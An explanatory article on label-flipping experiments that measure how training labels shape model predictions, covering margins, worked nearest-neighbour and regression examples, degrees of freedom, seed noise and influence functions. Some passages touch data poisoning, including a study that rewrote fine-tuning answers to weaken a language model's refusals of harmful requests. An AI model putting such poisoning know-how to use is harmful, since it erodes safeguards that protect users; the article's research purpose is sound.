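# Label flipping: measuring how strongly a trained model depends on particular training labels

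## What is a label-flipping experiment, and what does it measure?

A label-flipping experiment measures how strongly a machine-learning model depends on particular answers in its training data. An experimenter replaces some of those answers with different ones, trains a new model on the altered data, and compares it with a model trained on the original data. Researchers use such experiments to find the training examples that led to a questionable prediction, to estimate how much harm careless annotators or a saboteur could do, and to tell whether a model has learned a rule or stored individual answers.

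Label-flipping experiments study models trained by supervised learning. Each example in the training set pairs an input with a label, the answer attached to that input. The input might be a photograph and the label the word "cat". For language models, the label can be a whole reference solution or a record of which of two responses a person preferred. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs agree well with the labels, in the hope that the model will also do well on inputs outside the training set.

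Most classifiers compute a score for every class and predict the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If a photograph of a cat gets 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and −1 for "truck", its margin is 2. A negative margin means the prediction is wrong. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, recorded margins when they studied how the predictions of image classifiers vary with the training data, partly because recording only whether each prediction is right loses information about the model's confidence. A label flip that cuts the margin from 2 to 0.5 affects the model's scores without changing its prediction.

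### The procedure

The experimenter first trains a model on the original data and records its outputs on the inputs of interest. Next comes the flip: chosen labels change, while the inputs attached to them stay the same. Then the experimenter retrains, which means training again from the same starting procedure on the altered data. Merely continuing to train the old model would not do, since that model has already absorbed the original labels. Last comes the comparison. For a single input $x$ it can take the form

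$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}[m(x; D')] - \mathbb{E}[m(x; D)]$$

where $D$ is the original training set, $D'$ is the set with flipped labels, and $m(x; D)$ is the margin at $x$ of a model trained on $D$. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over repeated training runs, which the experimenter needs because of seed noise, the differences between runs on identical data that come from random initialisation and data order. Ilyas and colleagues averaged 20 runs for each altered training set, and 10,000 runs on the full CIFAR-10 set, a standard collection of small images, for the baseline.

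In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) took 9,632 sentences labeled "hate speech" or "not hate speech", deliberately switched 1,000 of the labels, and trained a linear model on the result. The model then classified a harmless test sentence, "We will never forget their heroism", as hate speech. One training sentence, "TRUTH NO LIE.", had a switched label, and correcting that label alone before training was enough for the model to classify the test sentence correctly. A flip replaces one label with another, and the new label may be the correct one.

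Holding everything else fixed takes some care. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on tracing model outputs back to training data, describes a test that deleted single examples from a small language model's training data. Models train on examples in batches, and deleting one example would ordinarily move every later example forward one place, changing all the later batches. The researchers therefore let the affected batch shrink from eight examples to seven and left the others unchanged. They also paired the runs by random seed. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on the full data and 50 models with one example missing, for a total of 2,550 runs. Flipping a label avoids the batch problem because it leaves the number of examples unchanged.

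Retraining this many times takes a lot of computation. Ilyas and colleagues could do it because one of their networks took about 17 seconds to train on half of the CIFAR-10 images, using a single graphics processor. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) points out that retraining once per example is usually infeasible for larger models, so researchers use estimates instead.

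### Which labels to flip, and what to record

The simplest design is to flip a randomly chosen fraction of the labels. Yang and colleagues, for instance, flipped from 0% to 90% of them in steps of ten percentage points. With two classes, each label has only one alternative, but with more, the experimenter has to choose the new label. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses both common methods. Symmetric noise picks the new class at random, while asymmetric noise picks a similar class, which is closer to the mistakes human annotators make.

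Targeted flips change the labels of a few chosen examples. In their mislabelling experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took the 2 to 256 training images estimated to most affect the model's prediction on each test image and gave them all the same wrong label. They used the incorrect class that already scored highest for the test image, on average, across models trained on the full data. These choices all make the flips more effective, so the results are close to a worst case and don't show what ordinary annotation errors would do.

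An experimenter can also flip the labels of a whole class or group. Because these flips all go in the same direction, the model can learn them as a rule, which it can't do with scattered random flips. Yang and colleagues did this with data on loan applicants. They gave every applicant a meaningless tag, "X" for 40% of them and "Y" for the rest, and then relabelled 90% of the qualified applicants with tag X as defaulters. For applicants the resulting model misclassified, they searched for a small set of training labels that would change the prediction if reversed. On average, tampered labels made up 60% of that set for applicants with tag X and 23% for those with tag Y, so the tampering also had some influence on predictions outside its own group.

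The experimenter separately chooses what to measure. The most direct measure is the change in one prediction, $\Delta(x)$ above. The experimenter can also look for the minimal flip set, the smallest set of training labels whose reversal changes a given prediction after retraining. For the model as a whole, the natural measure is the loss of accuracy on a test set.

Another measurement is whether the retrained model, given one of the altered examples again, predicts the flipped label. Li and colleagues could measure this without flipping any labels, because one of their image collections came with human labels, 40% of which were wrong. After 40 passes over the data, their classifiers predicted 99 to 100% of the wrong labels, compared with a much smaller share early in training. This is the measurement that matters for memorisation, and the result clearly depends on when training stops.

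Different measures can give different results for the same flips. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of random flips from zero to 30%, test accuracy did not noticeably decline, but the average size of the minimal flip set clearly fell. Many of the model's predictions had become easier to overturn, and test accuracy did not reveal this.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, define a training example's influence relative to the behaviour recorded, the change made to the data, and the training process that produces a new model after that change. They varied one of these at a time in logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, trained on pictures of clothing. The training problem has a single best solution, so they could compute reference effects accurately. Even so, the ranking of training examples by influence changed considerably when they recorded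 the margin instead of the loss (a measure of how badly a prediction misses its label), and again when they removed examples instead of giving them more weight. They did not test flips, but there is no obvious reason why flips would be an exception. A claim that a label "matters" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which behaviour was recorded and how the data was changed.

### An example to work by hand

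The k-nearest-neighbour classifier makes all of this easy to check because it needs almost no training beyond storing the training set. For a new input, it finds the k closest training inputs and predicts the most frequent label among them (Ihara Centurion, Chubarian and colleagues, 2023, *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning*). Retraining amounts to counting those labels again, and with k fixed in advance there is no seed noise.

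Suppose k is five and the input is an email that really is spam. Of its five nearest neighbours in the training set, four are labelled "spam" and one is labelled "genuine". With votes as scores, the margin is 4 − 1 = 3.

| Change to the training set | Spam | Genuine | Margin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 3 | Spam |
| Flip one spam neighbour | 3 | 2 | 1 | Spam |
| Flip two spam neighbours | 2 | 3 | −1 | Genuine |
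| Flip the genuine neighbour | 5 | 0 | 5 | Spam |
| Flip any labels outside the five | 4 | 1 | 3 | Spam |
| Remove two spam neighbours; the next two points are both spam | 4 | 1 | 3 | Spam |
| Remove two spam neighbours; the next two are one of each | 3 | 2 | 1 | Spam |
| Remove two spam neighbours; the next two are both genuine | 2 | 3 | −1 | Genuine |

The minimal flip set has two members, which can be any two of the four spam neighbours. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this result in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*. If the leading class has $s_a$ votes and the runner-up has $s_b$, then, ignoring ties, the prediction survives any $\lceil (s_a - s_b)/2 \rceil - 1$ changes to the training set. With a vote of 4 to 1, the prediction survives any single change.

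Flipping labels outside the five nearest neighbours doesn't change the prediction for this email, but it may well change the prediction for another email that lies closer to the flipped examples. Ihara Centurion and colleagues study how to choose at most m labels to flip so that as many predictions as possible change.

The claim that flipping a distant point's label does nothing holds only while k stays at five. Practical implementations often choose k by trying many values on the training set and keeping the one with the fewest errors, and then distant points can matter. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) shows an example in which adding one training point, too far away to be among the three nearest neighbours, raises the chosen k from three to five and reverses the prediction. A flipped label could have the same effect, because the errors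 used to choose k are counted by comparing predictions with the labels.

### Flipping a label and removing an example

Removal has a different effect in the last three rows of the table. When the experimenter removes a spam neighbour, the sixth-nearest point joins the vote, and the outcome depends on that point's label. If the email is surrounded by many spam emails, the experimenter can remove several neighbours without changing the outcome. At best, removing two neighbours has the same effect as flipping two, and only when both replacements are labelled "genuine".

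The difference between removing a point and flipping its label is clearer in a variant that Jia and colleagues also treat, where the voters are all the training points within a fixed distance, so nothing replaces a deleted point. If the vote is again 4 to 1 for spam, removing one spam neighbour makes it 3 to 1, and the margin falls by one. Flipping that neighbour's label makes it 3 to 2, and the margin falls by two, because spam loses a vote and "genuine" gains one. Reversing the prediction now takes four removals, since three only produce a tie, but it still takes just two flips.

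So an experimenter who removes an example learns what happens without a piece of evidence. An experimenter who flips its label takes the same evidence away and adds contrary evidence in its place. In the fixed-distance vote the two parts are equal and simply add up. In a neural network there is no reason to expect anything so neat, but both parts are still there, and a large effect of a flip does not by itself show that the original label was needed. Ilyas and colleagues draw the consequence. If removing a small set of training images makes the model misclassify a test image, those images were necessary for the correct answer. Flips can succeed even where the correct answer has plenty of other support, because consistent wrong labels send a stronger signal than missing examples do. (In their measurements, far fewer flips than removals sufficed.)

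In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) also compared deleting training examples with rewriting their answers, using language models. They selected the fine-tuning examples estimated to contribute most to a model's refusal of harmful requests. They then retrained from the same base model with the order of the data fixed, either without those examples or with their answers rewritten to encourage the opposite behaviour. The unaltered model scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a test of such refusals. Deleting the selected examples lowered the score to 0.825, which is hard to distinguish from noise because deleting random examples lowered it to 0.806. Rewriting the selected examples' answers lowered it to 0.416, but rewriting the answers of random examples also lowered it to 0.631, so a good part of the effect did not depend on which examples were rewritten.

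### What the experiment leaves out of view

A flipping experiment shows how training labels affect a model's outputs, but not how the model computes them. This hardly matters for the nearest-neighbour classifier, since anyone can follow the count. But a neural network might class the email as spam because of the email's general vocabulary, or because of one phrase it shares with a single training message, and the same flips could in principle produce the same $\Delta(x)$ in both cases. Ilyas and colleagues treat the whole process from training set to output as a black box and fit a simpler function to its behaviour.

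Because the experiment trains new models on each altered training set, its averages describe what the training procedure tends to produce from that data, not the particular model somebody has already deployed. Ilyas and colleagues say this explicitly of their own method, and they point to evidence that neural networks can behave very differently when only the random seed changes. If a deployed model gets an email wrong that most retrained copies get right, the experiment's results describe those copies better than the deployed model.

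## How far does one flipped label move a prediction?

For some models, a formula gives the exact effect of a flip without retraining. The simplest is least-squares regression, which fits a line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, by minimising the sum of squared differences between the fitted values and the labels. It can serve as a classifier if the two classes are labelled −1 and +1, with the sign of the fitted line at a new input giving the predicted class.

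### The hat matrix

Let the rows of a matrix $X$ hold the training inputs, with a column of ones for the intercept, and let the vector $y$ hold the labels. The fitted values are then

$$\hat{y} = Hy, \qquad H = X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$$

Statisticians call $H$ the hat matrix because it turns the labels $y$ into the fitted values $\hat{y}$. The labels do not appear in $H$, so the inputs alone determine how much weight each label gets. The prediction at a new input $x$ is also a weighted sum of the labels, $\sum_i w_i(x)\,y_i$. Flipping label $i$ from $y_i$ to $-y_i$ therefore changes the prediction by exactly $-2\,w_i(x)\,y_i$, with a factor of 2 because −1 and +1 are 2 apart.

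For the inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with labels −1, −1, −1, +1 and +1, the fitted line is $-0.2 + 0.6x$. Its value at 0.5 is 0.1, which is barely positive. The inputs average zero and their squares sum to 10, so the weight of label $i$ in the prediction at $x$ is $1/5 + x\,x_i/10$.

| Input | Label | Leverage | Weight at 0.5 | Prediction at 0.5 after flipping the label | Prediction at 0.5 after removing the point |
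|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.14 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 | +1 | 0.3 | 0.25 | −0.4 | −0.11 |
| 2 | +1 | 0.6 | 0.30 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

Flipping the label at 2 lowers the prediction by 0.6, changing it from positive to negative. Flipping the label at −2 raises the prediction by 0.2, so it stays positive. The effects of several flips add up, so flipping both labels lowers the prediction by 0.4.

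The last column shows that removing a point can be a poor substitute for flipping its label. The fitted line passes exactly through the point at 2, so removing that point changes nothing, although flipping its label has the largest effect in the table. At −2, the two operations move the prediction in opposite directions. The line there is at −1.4, below the label of −1, so the label was pulling the line up. Removing the point lets that end of the line drop, and the line tilts so that its value at 0.5 falls to zero. Flipping the label to +1 pulls the line up much harder, which raises the prediction.

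The leverage of a training point is its diagonal entry in $H$, the weight of its label in the fitted value at its own input. Flipping the label at 2 lowers the fitted value there from 1.0 to −0.2, a drop equal to 60% of the two-unit change in the label. Points at the ends have more leverage because a line pivots around its middle. A point with high leverage can still have little effect elsewhere. The point at −2 has a leverage of 0.6, but its label has a weight of only 0.1 in the prediction at 0.5.

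The five leverages sum to 2, which is the number of fitted parameters in a line (a slope and an intercept). Hauenstein, Dormann and Wood (2016) point out in *Computing AIC for black-box models using Generalised Degrees of Freedom* that the diagonal of the hat matrix always sums to the number of independent parameters in a linear model. With $p$ parameters and $n$ training points, the average leverage is therefore $p/n$. For a line fitted to a thousand points, this is 0.002, and flipping a label moves the fitted value at its own input by only 0.004 on average.

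### Kernel regression

Much the same holds for some models that fit curves. A kernel is a function $k(x, x')$ that measures how similar two inputs are. Kernel ridge regression predicts

$$\hat{f}(x) = k(x)^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1} y$$

where $K$ contains the similarities between all pairs of training inputs, $k(x)$ contains the similarities between $x$ and each training input, and $\lambda$ is a positive number that penalises complicated curves. This is again a weighted sum of labels. The weights are the entries of $(K + \lambda I)^{-1}k(x)$, and the effect of a flip is still $-2\,w_i(x)\,y_i$.

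The hat matrix is now $K(K + \lambda I)^{-1}$, and its diagonal sums to $\sum_j d_j/(d_j + \lambda)$, where the $d_j$ are the eigenvalues of $K$. If $K$ is invertible, every leverage approaches one as $\lambda$ approaches zero, and the curve passes through all the labels, including any wrong ones. When $\lambda$ is very large, the leverages shrink towards zero and the labels have little effect on the predictions. Very wide neural networks behave approximately like kernel regression, and some proofs of robustness to label flips use this approximation.

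The nearest-neighbour vote on the spam email fits the same pattern. Each of the five neighbours has weight 1/5, and every other training point has weight zero. A training point is its own nearest neighbour, so in a vote of $k$ neighbours its leverage is $1/k$, and the leverages of all $n$ training points sum to $n/k$.

All of this assumes that the kernel, $\lambda$ or $k$ was chosen without looking at the labels. If the labels influence the choice, as they often do with $k$, a flip can change the weights, and the formula is then no longer exact.

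### Generalised degrees of freedom

A neural network has no hat matrix, but an experimenter can still change a label, retrain, and see how far the fitted value at that input follows. In 1998 the statistician Jianming Ye turned this into a general measure of how flexible a modelling procedure is. He defined generalised degrees of freedom as the summed sensitivity of the fitted values to their own labels:

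$$\mathrm{GDF} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\hat{y}_i]}{\partial \mu_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the expected value of label $i$, and $\mathbb{E}[\hat{y}_i]$ is the average fitted value over the random variation in the labels. The sum equals the number of parameters for least squares and serves as an effective number of parameters for other models. Statisticians need this effective number because a model that follows its training labels closely also follows their errors, so it performs better on the training data than it will on new data.

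When the labels are measurements, such as birth weights in grams, the experimenter can add a little random noise to all of them at once, refit the model, and repeat. Hauenstein and colleagues did this with simulated data and, for ordinary linear models, recovered the known number of parameters. Binary labels can only be changed by a full flip, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. In their data on sperm whales around Antarctica, for example, observers either recorded whales at a location or did not. If a model's fitted values are not linear in the labels, a flip measures the average response between the two labels, which may differ from the response to a tiny change. The experimenter also cannot flip a large share of the labels at once, because that destroys the pattern the model is supposed to find. Flipping one label at a time avoids this but requires $n$ refits, and many repetitions of them if the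 training is random.

Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, adopted a compromise for neural networks with binary labels:

1. Pick $k$ of the $n$ labels at random, with $k$ much smaller than $n$. Flip them, train the network on the altered data, and record all $n$ fitted values.
2. Restore the labels, pick another $k$ from those not yet flipped, and train again. Continue until each label has had its turn, which takes $n/k$ fits, rounded up.
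3. Repeat the whole pass $N$ times with new random groups.
4. For each training example, regress its fitted values on its label across all the fits. The slope estimates the sensitivity for that example, and the sum of the $n$ slopes estimates the generalised degrees of freedom.

Since a label takes only two values, the slope in step 4 is the example's average fitted value in fits where its label was 1, minus the average in fits where it was 0. With 200 examples, groups of 20 and 100 passes, there are 1,000 fits, and each label is flipped in 100 of them. If an example's fitted probability averages 0.7 with the label 1 and 0.4 with the label 0, it contributes 0.3 to the sum. The other flipped labels in each group add noise to both averages. Because of them, the slope also describes the model's response in a data set with up to 10% of the labels wrong, not the original one.

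### What the networks did

Zhou and Landsittel first tried the method on 200 simulated examples whose labels were unrelated to the inputs. They used networks with one hidden layer and varied the number of inputs, the number of hidden units and the weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that corresponds to $\lambda$.

The estimate was 178 for a network with eight continuous inputs, ten hidden units and the weakest penalty, although such a network has only 101 parameters. Across 200 examples, this means that flipping an example's label moved its fitted probability by 0.89 on average, so the network was reproducing nearly every label even though the labels were pure noise. Making the penalty ten times stronger reduced the estimate to 116. With only two continuous inputs, the same change reduced it from 39 to 6.6.

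Parameter counts can also overstate a model's degrees of freedom. With two binary inputs, the estimate stayed near 3.7 whether the network had 9, 21 or 41 parameters. Two binary inputs have only four combinations, and a model that stored the average label for each would have exactly four degrees of freedom. With four binary inputs there are sixteen combinations, and the estimates for the larger networks were about 15.

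Cross-validation is another way to estimate the effective number of parameters. The experimenter splits the data into, say, ten parts, trains on nine of them, and tests on the part left out, until each part has been the test set once. The log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the labels, will be higher on the training data than on the parts left out, and the size of the gap gives the estimate. For the network with the flip-based estimate of 178, the gap was 404, which is hard to interpret as a number of parameters when there are only 200 labels to fit. Its standard error was 57, compared with 0.95 for the flip-based estimate.

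The two methods agreed better on real data when the model was small. Zhou and Landsittel used records of 189 births to predict low birth weight. Small models did best in cross-validation, including one that used the mother's weight and her histories of premature labour and hypertension. With five hidden units and a moderate penalty, this model had 6.8 degrees of freedom by flipping and 6.1 by cross-validation. A network with all eight candidate variables, ten hidden units and a weak penalty had 125 by flipping and 270 by cross-validation.

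They also compared labels produced by a network of the same design with labels produced by coin tosses. For networks with ten inputs and five or ten hidden units, the network's labels mostly gave the higher estimate, although coin-toss labels might be expected to do so because a network can only memorise them. With 1,000 examples and ten hidden units, the difference was about 102. With three inputs, most of the differences were small, and the coin-toss labels gave the higher estimate. An experimenter therefore can't tell from a high sum of sensitivities whether a network has learned a pattern or memorised noise.

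### Is the estimate reliable for binary labels?

Hauenstein and colleagues had judged the method much less favourably ten years earlier. They tried it on five kinds of model and found that, with binary labels, the result depended on $k$, the number of labels flipped at once. It varied by a factor of two for neural networks and for one kind of smooth regression, and it changed with $k$ in a different way for each kind of model. A stable estimate also required about 25 times as many model fits as cross-validation. They recommended repeated ten-fold cross-validation instead.

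Zhou and Landsittel report that their estimates hardly changed as $k$ rose from 1 to 20 out of 200, but this only partly answers the objection. They ran that check on labels that were unrelated to the inputs, so there was no signal for flipping to dilute. Hauenstein and colleagues used data with real patterns and went well beyond flipping 10% of the labels.

Their own results are kinder to the method than their conclusion, though. For one kind of model, logistic regression, the right answer is known, because it is the number of parameters:

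| Binary data set | Parameters | Estimate from flips | Estimate from cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 15 | 14.5 | 19.4 |
| Sperm whales | 7 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| Red foxes | 8 | 7.9 | 37.4 |

The flip-based estimate is closer to the known answer in two cases and equally close in the third. But the researchers chose $k$ for each kind of model after seeing how the estimates behaved, and for a neural network there is no known answer to tune against. It seems safest to report the estimate for several values of $k$ and to trust comparisons between similar models more than any single number.

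Gao and Jojic (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks*, changed labels slightly instead of flipping them. A network that outputs probabilities can train on fractional labels, so they added random noise, scaled by 0.00001, to the numbers encoding each label and trained again. Their networks, which were of a type now dated, had roughly one degree of freedom for every hundred parameters, and deeper networks had fewer than shallow ones with the same number of parameters. A tiny network for the exclusive-or function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, had nine parameters but four degrees of freedom. Gao and Jojic attributed this to symmetries among the parameters, but one would also expect four degrees of freedom from any network that reproduces its labels on the four possible inputs.

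One perturbed copy of the data was enough because both runs used the same random seed. The two networks therefore started from the same parameters and saw the examples in the same order. Otherwise, ordinary differences between training runs would have hidden the effect of changing the labels by 0.00001.

### Seed noise and the number of runs

Those ordinary differences are a problem for any flipping experiment on neural networks. Suppose a flip lowers the average margin on some input by half the standard deviation of that margin across seeds. If the experimenter trains one network on the original labels and one on the flipped labels, with independent seeds, the second network will have the higher margin about 36% of the time (assuming margins are normally distributed), and the experiment will get the direction of the effect wrong.

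Averaging over runs reduces the noise. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across seeds and there are $R$ runs in each arm of the experiment, the difference between the two average margins has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/R}$. To detect a true shift of size $\delta$ in a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a shift that really exists, the experimenter needs

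$$R = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For $\delta = 0.5\sigma$, the formula gives about 63 runs per arm, or 126 trained networks to measure the effect of one flip on one prediction. The number of runs grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting a shift of one standard deviation takes only 16 runs per arm, while detecting a tenth of that shift takes about 1,570.

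Reusing runs reduces the total needed. Each run can provide predictions for any number of test inputs, and the runs on the original data can serve as the baseline for many different flips. When that baseline is very large, the number of runs needed with the flipped label falls from 63 to about 32. Ilyas and colleagues used 20 runs per altered training set and a far larger baseline, so they could in principle have detected a shift of about 0.63 standard deviations.

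Pairing the runs by seed may also reduce the number needed, because some of the noise then cancels. With a correlation of 0.5 between the paired margins, about 32 pairs would give the same precision as 63 independent runs per arm. The correlation depends on the network and the length of training, so the experimenter has to measure it.

If an experimenter tests 1,000 labels that have no effect, about 50 will still appear significant at the 5% level, and the largest apparent effect will usually be more than three standard errors from zero. An experimenter who flips labels one at a time and reports the most influential should therefore use a stricter threshold or, better, measure that label's effect again with new seeds.

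The basic control is to change the seed and nothing else. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a fine-tuning project whose researchers had been comparing training recipes while tacitly assuming that running the same recipe twice would give the same score. When they varied only the seed, the variance between runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that people usually quote as the error. In a flipping experiment, the same control gives the distribution of prediction changes to expect when no label is flipped. A comparison with random flips is still needed to show whether the chosen label matters more than a randomly chosen one.

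"Seed" covers several sources of randomness, and they don't contribute equally. *The FID Lottery* (2026) varied one source at a time in training image generators and measured the spread in a standard image-quality score. The score's standard deviation was 0.438 when everything varied, 0.336 when only the random noise that this kind of training adds to the images varied, 0.294 when only the initial parameters varied, and 0.221 when only the order of the data varied. The paper also reports training 24 models with every seed fixed, which left only rounding differences from running on several processors, and concludes that these did not drive the spread. An experimenter who fixes the initialisation and shuffles only the data will therefore tend to underestimate seed noise.

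### Single examples against seed noise

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested whether the effect of one training example can be distinguished from this noise. They removed examples instead of flipping labels. Their data sets were small enough to test every pair of a training image and a test image, with 150 training images of handwritten digits from three classes in one and 500 training images from CIFAR-10 in the other. They trained a small network ten times with each example and ten times without it, took the last five saved versions from each run, and tested whether the average change in loss on each test image differed from zero.

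The effect of one flipped label mostly did not stand out from the noise between training runs. When the initial parameters varied between runs, the average p-value was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for CIFAR-10. A well-calibrated test would average 0.5 if no example had any effect, so the second figure suggests that the test was imperfect and that these values are a rough guide at best. When only the composition of the batches varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487, so the initial parameters were the larger source of noise, as in the image generators. Larger models had higher p-values. A vision transformer, a more complex type of network, averaged 0.786 on the digits even with the initial parameters fixed.

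Some pairs of images did show a consistent effect in nearly all the experiments, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend making claims about individual examples only for pairs like these. Their result matters more because the training sets were small, and the effect of one image is much easier to detect among 150 than among 50,000. However, flipping a label will often have a larger effect than removing the example, and so need fewer runs to detect, though removal experiments can't show how much larger.

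Later work includes the noise in the definition of influence. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) defines a training example as influential if an observer who sees only the results of training can tell whether the example was in the data. In the simplest case, the results follow a normal distribution with or without the example, and the influence is the difference between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The shift of half a standard deviation in the calculation above would be an influence of 0.5. An observer who saw a single run could then guess correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The same definition applies to flips if the flipped data set replaces the one without the example. Measuring influence directly would take hundreds of retrainings with and without the example, so Panda and colleagues approximate it from the updates within a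 single run.

An average effect may not be enough to decide which data to delete. Suppose that removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by a full point, but only in one run out of ten. The average gain is the same. Someone who trains once should remove the first example, but someone who trains many times and keeps the best model may do better to remove the second.

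A change in the data can also alter the spread of the results while barely moving their average. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, demonstrated this in a small regression problem. Removing one training point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions of different runs diverge sharply. They found similar examples among images of handwritten digits and confirmed the effect by retraining. In a flipping experiment, this could make a comparison of average margins misleading. Suppose the margin averages 1 both before and after a flip, but its standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 1. If the margins are normally distributed, the share of runs that get the input wrong rises from about 2% to 16%, but the test described above would detect no change. The experimenter can catch this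 without training more models by comparing the spread of the existing runs and their share of wrong predictions, as well as their averages.

Changing a large part of the training set moves predictions more than flipping one label does, but seed noise can still exceed the effect. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained models on many random subsets of the same data. They divided the variance between runs on the same subset by the variance due to the choice of subset. The ratio was 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, so the seed mattered more than the subset. It was 0.19 for a language model trained to judge whether a sentence answers a question and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. The seed mattered much less in these two models, but the effect of a single label might still not be visible.

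Noise this large weakens the correlation between predicted and measured effects. If $\lambda$ now stands for the ratio of seed noise to signal, and each measurement averages $R$ runs, noise multiplies the correlation by $1/\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}$. On CIFAR-10, even a perfect prediction would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with single runs and 0.77 with averages of five. Testing more subsets doesn't remove this bias. Vary and colleagues instead train at least two models per subset, estimate the noise from the disagreement between them, and subtract its contribution. They matched the accuracy of the usual five-run procedure with between a fifth and a half of the training runs. The same correction should work for a large collection of flips. It would show how much the effects of different labels differ once noise is removed, even if no single effect were measured precisely.

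*MAGIC* (2025) considers the effect on a single deployed model, which an average over runs doesn't describe. If the experimenter holds the initial parameters, the data order and every other random choice fixed, any change in the output comes from the change in the data, so a single retraining measures the effect on that model. But the result applies to that seed. A flip that reverses the deployed model's prediction might leave the prediction unchanged in most other runs, and the experimenter has to vary the seed to find out.

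## Can the effect of a flip be estimated without retraining?

Measuring the effect of one flip on one prediction can take more than a hundred training runs, so nobody does it for every label in a large training set. An influence estimate replaces retraining with a first-order calculation on the trained model. The estimate is exact for least-squares regression and usually close for other simple models. For neural networks it often differs from the result of retraining, and researchers have debated what it measures instead.

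### Deriving the estimate

Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples,

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x_i, y_i, \theta)$$

The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. At the minimum $\hat\theta$, the gradients of the individual examples cancel out, so every entry of the average gradient is zero. The Hessian $H$ is a table of second derivatives, which measure how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter moves, and so how sharply the loss curves.

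Flipping label $i$ from $y_i$ to $y_i'$ replaces one term of the sum. At the old parameters, the average gradient is then no longer zero but $d_i/n$, where

$$d_i = \nabla L(x_i, y_i', \hat\theta) - \nabla L(x_i, y_i, \hat\theta)$$

is the new-label gradient minus the old-label gradient. Retraining moves the parameters to wherever the gradient is zero again. A small move $\Delta\theta$ changes the gradient by about $H\Delta\theta$, so the move has to satisfy $H\Delta\theta + d_i/n \approx 0$. For a whole set $S$ of flips, the differences add up:

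$$\Delta\theta \approx -\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\sum_{i \in S} d_i$$

To get the change in a margin, a probability or a test loss, the experimenter multiplies $\Delta\theta$ by the gradient of that quantity.

This argument adapts one that Koh and Liang (2017) brought into machine learning from statistics in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Statisticians had used it since the 1970s to find influential observations in small regression problems. The sign is easy to get wrong. Yang and colleagues omit the minus sign from the formula for flips, and Koh and Liang have one minus sign too many in one of their approximations for a changed example. With the wrong sign, a search for flips that lower a probability would pick the flips that raise it.

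The formula is exact for least-squares regression. With half the squared error as the loss, $d_i$ is $2y_i x_i$, and the formula reduces to $-2w_i(x)\,y_i$, the same effect that the hat matrix gives. Flipping a label doesn't change the Hessian, which depends only on the inputs in this case. The corresponding estimate for removal is only approximate, because it ignores the change in the Hessian when a point is removed. In the earlier example with five points, the estimated prediction at 0.5 after removing the point at −2 is 0.06, while the refitted line gives 0.

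A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so computing its inverse directly is infeasible. Koh and Liang compute $H^{-1}$ times the gradient of the test prediction without forming the Hessian, by repeatedly multiplying a single example's Hessian by a vector. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as one gradient. This procedure is run once per test input, after which each candidate flip requires only one gradient difference and one dot product. The text classifiers of Yang and colleagues were small enough to invert the Hessian directly. Going through the whole training set for one test input took them between 19 and 299 milliseconds on a laptop processor.

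### Flips and removals in logistic regression

Logistic regression turns a score $x^\top\theta$ into a probability between 0 and 1. Let $p$ be the probability that the trained model gives to the label 1 for some training input $x$. The gradient of that example's loss is $-(1-p)x$ if its label is 1 and $px$ if its label is 0. Flipping the label from 1 to 0 therefore changes the gradient by

$$px - \left(-(1-p)x\right) = x$$

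A flip changes the gradient by exactly the input vector $x$, whatever the parameters are. Removing the example only takes away its old gradient, a change of $(1-p)x$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the old label. The first-order effect of a flip is therefore $1/(1-p)$ times that of a removal. This ratio is 2 at $p = 0.5$, 10 at $p = 0.9$ and 100 at $p = 0.99$.

When the model gives the old label a probability of 0.99, the example has almost no pull on the model, so removing it changes little. The same example with the opposite label would pull nearly as hard as any example can. If the model gives the old label a probability of only 0.1, perhaps because the label is wrong, correcting the label has only about 1.1 times the effect of deleting the example.

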